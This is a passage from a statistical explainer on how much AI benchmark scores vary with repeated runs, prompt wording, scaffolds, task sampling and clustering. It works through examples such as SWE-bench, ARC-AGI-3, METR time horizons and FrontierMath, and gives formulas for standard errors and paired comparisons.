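C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose an agent solves a task in 8 of 10 runs. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible sets of five runs, C(8, 5) = 56 contain only successes, so the task scores 22% on pass^5. Every set contains at least one success, so the task scores 100% on pass@5.

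DeepSWE-preview, in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt. In a typical set of five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). It therefore solved about 37% of tasks on some attempts but not others, and never solved the remaining 47%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 less than 1%. The real figures are closer together because there are many tasks that the agent either nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

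Anyone comparing a new score with a forecast should check which of these measures the score uses. This agent's pass@5 score is 18.5 points higher than its single-attempt score. The largest such gap among the 12 configurations was 24.9 points, twice the surprise in the opening example. In the documentation agent that Gupta and colleagues studied, the search found the right page for an average of 61.5% of questions per run. It found the page at least once in ten runs for 69.4% of questions and in all ten runs for 50.9%.

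Only tasks with an uncertain outcome make the total move. If the chance of solving a task is p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), which is zero when success or failure is certain and largest at 50%. The average of p² over the tasks is pass^2, so if the N tasks in a benchmark are independent,

variance of the score between runs = (pass@1 − pass^2) / N

Testers can also estimate this variation by counting flips, the tasks that a model solves in one run and fails in another. If f of the test's N tasks flip between two runs, the standard deviation of a single run's score is about √(f/2)/N.

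Yang and colleagues counted 113 flips among 980 Web-Bench tasks for the coding model MiniMax M2.7, and 104 among 820 for GLM-5. For MiniMax M2.7, the formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, even though one task in nine changed. That estimate is probably too low, because an early failure in a Web-Bench project also decides the results of the tasks after it. Yang and colleagues count every flip as noise, but a few may be due to a difference between the two runs. In one run, the agent got extra feedback before its second attempt at a task, which could affect which later tasks it reached.

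In other tests too, results on individual tasks vary between runs while the total stays steady, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. In *AgentLens* (2026), GLM-5.1 had mixed results on 16 of 32 scenarios over five runs, yet its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests models on particle physics software, 49 of 280 combinations of model and task changed between pass and fail over five runs, but the standard deviation of the models' mean scores averaged 1.3 points. A surprising result on one task is therefore much more likely to disappear in a second run than a surprising total.

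### Small tests and newer models

The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on Arabic-language models, ran six models three times on each benchmark, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The largest variation was on a test with 100 questions, where the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. On ArabicMMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, it averaged 0.17. The difference in the number of questions would alone predict about 0.26, so it accounts for most of the gap between the two tests.

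These benchmarks mainly ask for answers to questions. Repeated runs of newer models on agentic coding tests show more variation:

| Model | Test | Mean score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | EvoWeb | 69.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | EvoWeb | 62.2 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | EvoWeb | 60.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | EvoWeb | 27.7 | 4.3 |
| Hy4-Preview | Accelerate Bench | 35.8 | 3.9 |
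| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Accelerate Bench | 29.7 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | Accelerate Bench | 26.2 | 1.3 |

In *EvoWeb* (2026), an agent extends 32 web applications through ten successive requests each. The benchmark's scoring gives extra weight to early mistakes, which makes the total more sensitive to how a run begins. An agent that gets the first request half right and the other nine fully right scores 50 out of 100, but it scores 95 if the half-right request comes last. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs run faster, Hy4-Preview scored between 32.7 and 40.2 but came first in every round.

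Three runs are too few to conclude from the table that the strongest models are also the steadiest. With so few runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. The EvoWeb figures also use a formula that, for three runs, gives values about a fifth lower than the usual one. It is safer to conclude only that stronger models' scores still vary from run to run.

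How much a score varies between runs may also depend on how the model achieved it. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), researchers repeated long runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. Gains from careful engineering stayed about the same size across runs, while gains that depended on a new insight varied more.

When a test has only one task, random variation can't average out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between runs of one combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. When they compared two combinations that used the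 same model, averaging three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28–44% of the time. A larger model was clearly better on average, by 0.0091, but the smaller model still scored higher 28% of the time when they compared a single run of each.

### What a second and third run buy

Averaging n independent runs divides the variance between runs by n. With the median standard deviation on SWE-bench Verified, the error from this variance falls from 1.5 points with one run to 1.1 with two and 0.9 with three. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that testers need 2 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points between two agents at the usual 5% significance level. They need 9 runs of each for a difference of 2 points and 36 for 1 point.

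A second run also lets testers measure the noise. The best way to do this with two runs is to count the tasks whose result changed, which uses the result of every task. Comparing the total scores is much less informative, because two noisy runs can have the same total by chance.

Dividing by n is valid only when the score is the average of all the runs. The best of three runs overstates the average by about 0.85 standard deviations, or 1.3 points in the SWE-bench example, and the best of ten by 2.3 points. Repeating only the disappointing runs causes a similar bias. The runs must also be independent. Runs within an hour of each other on the same server may share a temporary fault, so runs on different days are better.

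Repeating a test changes the estimate more when run noise is large compared with the other noise. In the opening example, run noise was only ± 2 points, so three runs that average 52% raise the estimate to 46.3%, compared with 46.0% after one run. If run noise were ± 4.3 points, as for GPT-5.6 Luna on EvoWeb, and everything else stayed the same, the estimate would be 44.6% after one run and 45.7% after three.

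Forecasters can also predict the second run's score. With a run noise of ± 2, run-to-run luck accounts on average for only about 1 of the 12 points of surprise, so the second score should be around 51%. Another high score is therefore weak evidence that the capability is really that high, because the second run uses the same prompt and tasks.

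## How much a score moves with the prompt and the set-up

A score depends on choices that testers make before the first run, such as how to word the questions, which tools to provide and how long to let the model work. Averaging repeated runs does not remove the effect of these choices, and two teams can choose sensibly and still get scores many points apart. With recent models, the wording usually shifts a total score by a few points at most, while the scaffold can shift it by tens of points.

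### Wording and format

Early studies found that scores depended heavily on details a human reader would barely notice. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another, so changing the format could reverse which of two models scored higher.

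In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average, but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that much of this variation came from the scoring. Some automatic scorers accept an answer only in one exact form. Others ignore what the model writes and compare the probabilities it assigns to the listed options. Both can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in other words. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored most of the results both automatically and with a second model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's automatic scores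 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the second model judged the answers, Gemma-2 averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

Their results on mathematics problems support this explanation. The automatic scorer could recognise equivalent expressions in those problems, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's. Strict scoring can even push a model's score below chance. Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard four-option science questions, because answers in the wrong format received no credit.

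The dispute isn't fully settled. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models and still found some sensitivity when it altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table gives the points lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
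|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Stray characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Evaluators proofread their prompts, so the first row is more relevant to everyday use than to published scores. Paraphrasing is closest to the choice evaluators face, and the two models differ a lot on it. GPT-5's drop in score may overstate the problem, because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning and ran each condition only once. They also asked for the answer as a letter, so formatting may explain part of the drop.

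Romanou and colleagues attribute more than a quarter of the variance in these two models' results to changes in the prompts. This is variance on individual questions, and much of it cancels in the total, as it does between repeated runs. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) calls the variance of a single question across prompts local variance, and that of the average score global variance. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the variance per question is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If a quarter of that comes from the prompt and the results on different questions change independently, the prompt gives the total a standard deviation of √(0.04/1,000), or 0.6 points. In the study by Hua and colleagues, human graders reached the same verdict across all 12 prompts on only 73% of questions, although total scores barely moved. The prompt becomes a serious source of noise in the total when it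 shifts the results on many questions in the same direction, as typos do.

Rankings are less stable than scores because many models score nearly the same. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German-language benchmark for public administration, switching from a generic to a specific prompt raised the average on one measure by 0.028, compared with a gap of 0.121 between the best and worst of 15 models. Some models still moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking.

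### Scaffolds, effort and memory

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as the prompt's wording. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, controls what the model keeps in memory and when it has to stop. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules, a model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces a poor result for GPT-5.6 Sol to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

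The benchmark's organisers later tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of scaffold on unpublished games. The percentages come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

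Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, changes the score by up to 45 points with the standard scaffold but only 3 with the other. The effects of scaffold and effort therefore can't be estimated separately and added up.

Most differences between scaffolds are smaller. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Snorkel AI's results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, list Gemini 3 Pro at 73.9% in the scaffold Terminus 2 and 65.8% in Google's Gemini CLI. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored almost the same in both, at 65.6% and 65.8%.

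Some of the most dramatic comparisons come from small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-4o in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, and the model's scores ranged from 40% to 67%. The gap is four tasks, and the noise from running each task only once was about half that.

Across many models and benchmarks, the choice of model affects scores more than the choice of scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models in four scaffolds. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models was 45 points, and the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 9 points. But this analysis assumes each scaffold has the same effect on every model, so a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another can appear to make no difference.

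Stronger models may not be less sensitive to the scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Stronger models' scores varied less between scaffolds when a pass required 80% of full credit (the correlation between strength and variation was −0.73), but not when it required full credit (+0.16).

### The same tasks in Vivaria and Inspect

The evaluation organisation METR had to measure the effect of its set-up when it moved its tasks from Vivaria, a system it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AISI. METR summarises a model's results as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It estimated time horizons for five models on the same tasks in both systems.

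| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

METR also compared each model's success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR thinks its scaffold, including the prompts, slightly improved their performance. The 34% difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically significant, so it may be ordinary variation between runs.

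The differences go in both directions, so no conversion factor would correct for them. If neither system is better on average, the pairs of results for the five models imply that a horizon measured once is typically off by roughly 18% because of the run and the set-up together. That figure may be too high for newer tasks. When METR ran three of the models on an updated set of tasks, each model's horizons in the two systems differed by at most 3 minutes, and o3 did slightly better in Inspect. The choice of tasks adds much more uncertainty. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in Vivaria, which takes this into account, runs from 104 to 1,285 minutes.

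### Why two honest evaluators disagree

Epoch AI reports that four widely used implementations of GPQA Diamond all word the prompt differently and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. These differences had little effect on the open model gpt-oss. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures, about as much as they vary with a single implementation.

How evaluators access the model can matter more. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on an agent benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one. Companies that host open models sometimes cut answers short or return errors that count as failures. One host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI found that hosts served the newer model it tested noticeably worse than established models. Early scores may therefore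 be the least reliable, even though forecasters are most likely to react to them.

Evaluators still mostly get similar scores on simple tests. When Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own, most were close. In one exception, Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55 ± 3% over 16 runs.

The best-known disagreement is over the score of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems, when other models managed less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10% (TechRepublic, *OpenAI's o3*).

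According to BusinessGhana, Epoch AI suggested three possible reasons for the 15-point gap: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, used more computing power, or tested on a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). Chance differences between the two sets of problems would typically produce a gap of about 4 points, so they are unlikely to explain this one. The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested the preview version, said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products. More computing power clearly raised the preview's score on an earlier ARC benchmark, which ARC Prize measured at 76% with limits on computing and 88% without them.

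OpenAI's December announcement had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's later result, so the two evaluators did not contradict each other. The 25% was evidence about what OpenAI could get from an unreleased model with a lot of computing power, and a forecaster who used it to predict the released product's 10% would have been far too high. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's tests and 11% in Epoch AI's.

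### Treating the prompt as a random draw

When forecasters update on a score, they can treat the prompt as one draw from the many that a reasonable evaluator might have written, and count the spread in scores between prompts as part of the noise.

In the opening example, forecasters expected 40 ± 5% and the model scored 52%. Suppose the testers write four more prompts and run the benchmark once with each. The five scores are 52%, 43%, 47%, 51% and 47%.

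1. The average is 48.
2. The deviations from the average are 4, −5, −1, 3 and −1. Their squares add up to 52, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of prompts) gives a variance of 13.
3. Some of this is noise between runs, which has a standard deviation of 2 points and so a variance of 4. The prompts account for the remaining 9, or ± 3 points.
4. The average of five prompts has a variance of 13/5, or 2.6. The choice of tasks adds 3.5², or 12.25, because every prompt used the same tasks. The total is 14.85, or ± 3.9 points.
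5. The update weight is 25/(25 + 14.85), or 0.63, and the estimate moves from 40% to 45%.

With only the first prompt, the estimate was 46%. The extra prompts give the evidence more weight, but they also show that the first prompt's score was high partly by luck, so the estimate falls slightly.

Five prompts are enough for a useful average but give only a rough estimate of the spread. In this example, the true standard deviation between prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. Evaluators can improve the estimate by pooling results from similar models and benchmarks. They should also vary the prompts in ways that occur in real evaluations, because deliberately damaged prompts would exaggerate the spread.

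Developers can try several set-ups and report the best score, so published scores are often not random draws. The highest score from five equally good prompts is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above the average, or about 4 points here. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI said in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra that the model's scores were the highest at any reasoning effort. Forecasters should correct for this selection only if they forecast the score for an average set-up, because a forecast extrapolated from the best scores developers reported earlier already includes it.

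The same post also gave three different scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath: 87.8% when it first went online, then 78%, then 83%. The tier has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so those percentages correspond to 36, 32 and 34 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run.

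Scaffolds can be treated as draws in the same way, but evaluators rarely try more than a few. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate how well a benchmark would rank models if someone repeated it with other tasks and scaffolds:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models. T is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks, and S is the equivalent for scaffolds. R is the remaining noise, and t and s are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would stay the same.

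Adding tasks reduces every noise term except S/s. If S is half as large as M and the testers use one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. Three scaffolds raise the limit to 0.86. In the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, unlimited tasks would have improved reliability by at most 0.097. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates of S are uncertain.

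This formula is for rankings, which don't change when a scaffold raises every model's score equally. In a comparison between a score and a forecast, that shared effect also counts as noise.

### When the set-up is part of what is being measured

A company that wants to use a particular model in a particular scaffold has no reason to count the scaffold as noise. Hardy and colleagues find that benchmarks rank fixed combinations of model and scaffold very consistently, with reliabilities of at least 0.935, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. If the forecast in the opening example was for the exact prompt and scaffold the testers used, the calculation should omit the ± 3 points for set-up. The estimate then moves to 47.3% instead of 46%.

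A known difference in set-up should shift the expected score rather than widen its margin of error. If the forecasters assumed a standard scaffold and the testers used one that usually adds 8 points, the expected score rises to 48%, and the surprise shrinks from 12 points to 4.

For questions about the most a model can do, such as whether it could carry out a cyberattack, the best reasonable set-up matters most, and an average over set-ups is the wrong measure. Failure under a weak set-up is poor evidence of inability. GPT-6 Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another, and the average, 81%, doesn't describe its performance in either. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, because one is for comparing models under identical conditions and the other measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

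Up to a point, giving an agent more computing resources can mainly prevent technical crashes, and beyond that point it can help the agent solve more tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of memory and processing power. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut the share of tasks that crashed for technical reasons from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limits raised the score by almost 4 more points, while crashes fell by only 1.6 percentage points, because the agent could install large software packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. The total gain over the strictest limits was 6 points.

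Terminal-Bench has since used this method to set the resources for version 4.0. It gives agents eight hours per task, a limit the strongest models rarely exceed. Its maintainers now require a complete rerun whenever they change the prompts, tools or resources.

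## What a small set of tasks can show

A different set of equally good tasks would have given the same model a somewhat different score. Repeating the runs or changing the prompts does not reduce this variation, which is often the largest source of noise on a small benchmark.

### The standard error of a score

The methods that evaluators now commonly use for this noise come from Miller, who adapted them from the social sciences. Suppose a model would solve a share p of some large population of tasks, and a benchmark contains n of those tasks, picked independently at random. If the model attempts each task once, the standard error of its score is

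√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 30 tasks and a true success rate p of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points. With 500 tasks it is 2.2 points. Evaluators don't know p, so they use the observed score instead. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so a score of 50% on 30 tasks is compatible with a true success rate from 32% to 68%.

The formula already includes the luck of a single run, so adding run noise separately would count it twice. In the opening example, the choice of tasks contributed ± 3.5 points and the runs ± 2. Together they make ± 4, which matches the formula's result for a benchmark of about 150 tasks. The table shows how the update in that example depends on the number of tasks, with the forecast held at 40 ± 5%, the score at 52%, and the uncertainty from the prompt and set-up at ± 3 points.

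| Tasks | Standard error | Update weight | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ± 10.0 | 0.19 | 42.2% |
| 50 | ± 7.1 | 0.30 | 43.6% |
| 150 | ± 4.1 | 0.49 | 45.9% |
| 500 | ± 2.2 | 0.64 | 47.7% |
| 2,000 | ± 1.1 | 0.71 | 48.5% |

Beyond about 500 tasks, most of the remaining noise comes from the set-up, and extra tasks add little.

Benchmarks with a few dozen tasks remain common where each task is expensive. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) has 26 tasks in which agents design optical devices and test them in simulators, and some agents take about two hours per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 47.4 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 39.7, each with a 95% interval of about ± 9 points. (When tasks earn partial credit, as they do here, the observed variance of the task scores replaces p(1 − p).)

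The standard error formula assumes that tasks are drawn at random, which is an idealisation. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 100 most recent free problems from the programming site LeetCode. They acknowledge that this is a complete list from one period and not a random sample of anything larger. A standard error accounts only for chance in which tasks are drawn. If a benchmark's builders choose tasks in a way that favours some models or skills, the score can be further from a model's wider capability than the formula implies.

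### Related tasks count for less

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which correct for this. For every pair of questions in the same group, the calculation multiplies their deviations from the average score. It then divides the sum of these products by n² and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If a model tends to succeed or fail on whole groups, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

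Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the standard error was 0.44 points without the correction and 1.34 with it. With this threefold increase, the 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in ten languages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

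If every group has m tasks and results within a group correlate at ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey researchers call the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much a small model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The correlation between variants was about 0.74, so the design effect was 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the right value 51% of the time.

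Even a weak correlation between tasks in the same group matters when the groups are large. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and Qiu found that the typical correlation within a project was about 0.034. If each project supplied an equal share of the tasks, about 42, the design effect would be 2.4, and the 500 tasks would be equivalent to about 210 independent ones for estimating how well an agent repairs software in general. The real shares are unequal, which lowers that number further.

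Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups, because the variation between groups is hard to estimate. With ten templates, 95% intervals computed by resampling whole groups contained the right value 85% of the time. When 40 SWE-bench tasks all came from one project, the intervals never contained it. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from other models' earlier results. Using ten earlier SWE-bench submissions, this predicted the extra spread for a typical new submission to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects.

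### Zero successes in ten attempts

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals are too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 tasks with known success rates, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals based on the theorem contained it 92.5% of the time.

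Most of this shortfall comes from scores of 0% and 100%. If a model fails every task, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error, as if the evaluators were certain that the model could never succeed. In the simulations, every true success rate was equally likely beforehand, so every total from 0 to n was equally likely. With 10 tasks, 2 of the 11 possible totals produce an interval of zero width, so at most 82% of the intervals can contain the true rate.

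Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals that start from a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), and cover 95% of the posterior. In the simulations, these intervals had close to the right coverage even with very few tasks. The Wilson interval, an older formula that doesn't need a prior, did about as well.

Suppose a model fails 10 out of 10 independent tasks. The posterior for its true success rate is Beta(1,11), which has a mean of 8% and puts 95% of the probability below 24%. A direct calculation gives a similar limit, since a model that solves 25% of such tasks would fail ten in a row with probability 0.75^10, or 5.6%. True success rates up to about 25% therefore remain plausible. The Bayesian and Wilson intervals, which leave out 2.5% at each end, both extend to 28%. After 100 failures in 100 tasks, 95% of the probability would be below 3%.

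Bowyer and colleagues use an even prior on purpose, so that the interval reflects only the test results. Forecasters with other relevant evidence should include it in their prior. If they start from Beta(1,9), a weakly supported estimate of a 10% success rate, ten failures lower the estimate to 5%, with a 95% probability that the true rate is below 15%. If they start from Beta(10,90), the same estimate with stronger support, ten failures lower it only to 9%.

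The choice of interval matters less for scores in the middle of the range. Wang notes that with 100 questions, the bell-curve method has significant errors only in the tails. The simple update rule is therefore adequate for a score of 52% on 100 tasks. Evaluators should instead count successes and failures when a score is close to 0% or 100%, as it often is in tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

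A forecast for a new model often starts from its predecessor's score. When both models attempt the same tasks, much of the sampling noise cancels, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the models on each task. Its standard error is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the models' results across tasks.

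Suppose the old model solves 250 of 500 tasks and the new one solves 275, a gain of 5 points. If evaluators know only the totals, the standard error of the gain is 3.2 points, so the gain is 1.6 standard errors. Now suppose they also have the results for each task, and the new model solved 75 tasks that the old one failed and failed 50 that the old one solved. The other 375 tasks, on which the models agree, don't help show which model is better. The standard error is now about √(75 + 50), or 11.2 tasks, which is 2.2 points. The same gain is therefore 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in either direction only about one time in 40.

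In PhysDesignBench, GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points, which is 1.2 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. If the two agents' task scores had a correlation of 0.7, the lead would be 2.2 standard errors. Readers can't calculate the correlation from the total scores, which is why Miller asks developers to publish paired differences or correlations.

Evaluators can use the same quantities to plan a test, which statisticians call power analysis. Miller's formula for the number of independent questions is

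n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference that the evaluators want to detect, and the constants give them an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the models' true success rates. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's single answers to the same question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of times each model answers each question. With ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the answers, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. (Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but that correlation gives 1/12, which would require 727 questions.) If single answers have a variance of 1/6, as in another of Miller's examples, and each model answers each question once, detecting the same difference takes almost 3,900 questions.

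Far fewer tasks are enough to detect a large difference. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished evaluations to find what share of the tasks would usually give the same verdict on two agents as the whole benchmark. A share counted as enough if partial runs gave a wrong verdict in at most 5% of cases and no verdict in at most 25%, and included every group of tasks in roughly the right proportion. The share needed was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for tau-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. Huang counted even a one-task lead on the full benchmark as a real difference, which makes it very hard to reach an early verdict on closely matched agents.

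Wang measured how much of the noise in comparisons between models is data noise, from the choice of questions, and how much is prediction noise, from the models' answers. The all-pairs method runs a paired comparison on every pair of models in a benchmark. It also separates the two kinds of noise when each model has answered each question several times. Wang applied it to millions of answers across many benchmarks.

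For two models with similar scores, the total noise (the standard error of the paired difference) was usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). The 2.2 points in the example above fit this rule. Readers can therefore estimate whether a published gain is significant without seeing the individual answers.

Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in these paired comparisons. It was about twice as large on the mathematics test MATH500, and six times as large on SWE-bench Verified for two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point. Similar models tend to have difficulty with the same questions, so pairing cancels that shared difficulty but leaves the random variation between each model's runs. Averaging several answers per question can then make the comparison much more precise. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval,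 two models' scores must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

At a low temperature, however, prediction noise shrinks and data noise can be larger, as Wang found on the code-reasoning test CRUXEval. Wang's analysis covers only benchmarks that mark answers as right or wrong. It also doesn't account for clustering, and doing so would increase the data noise.

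### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

Wang's finding applies to the difference between two models. When forecasters want to know one model's capability, the difficulty of the tasks doesn't cancel, and repeated runs help much less. Repeated runs of a task behave like a group of related questions, so the design effect applies to them too. If the results of different runs on the same task have a correlation of ρ, then m runs are worth

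m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts at different tasks. As m grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. Here ρ is the share of the variance in single results that comes from some tasks being harder than others.

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 100 LeetCode problems, one of which they had to drop, with two prompts. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.74, so five runs gave only as much information as 1.26 independent attempts, and infinitely many would have given as much as 1.34. Compared with a single run, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. Even with five runs of each model, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

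The opening example has almost the same correlation. The choice of tasks contributes a variance of 3.5² = 12.25 and the runs contribute 2² = 4, so ρ is 12.25/16.25, or about 0.75.

Agents can be less consistent. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave models with web search up to 64 attempts at each question. On GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, of which it solved 6.6%. GPT-5's ρ on the same questions was 0.63. When ρ is 0.30, repeated runs of one task give at most as much information as 3.3 independent attempts, however many runs there are.

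The table gives the standard error, in points, of a 50% score when evaluators can afford 400 attempts in total.

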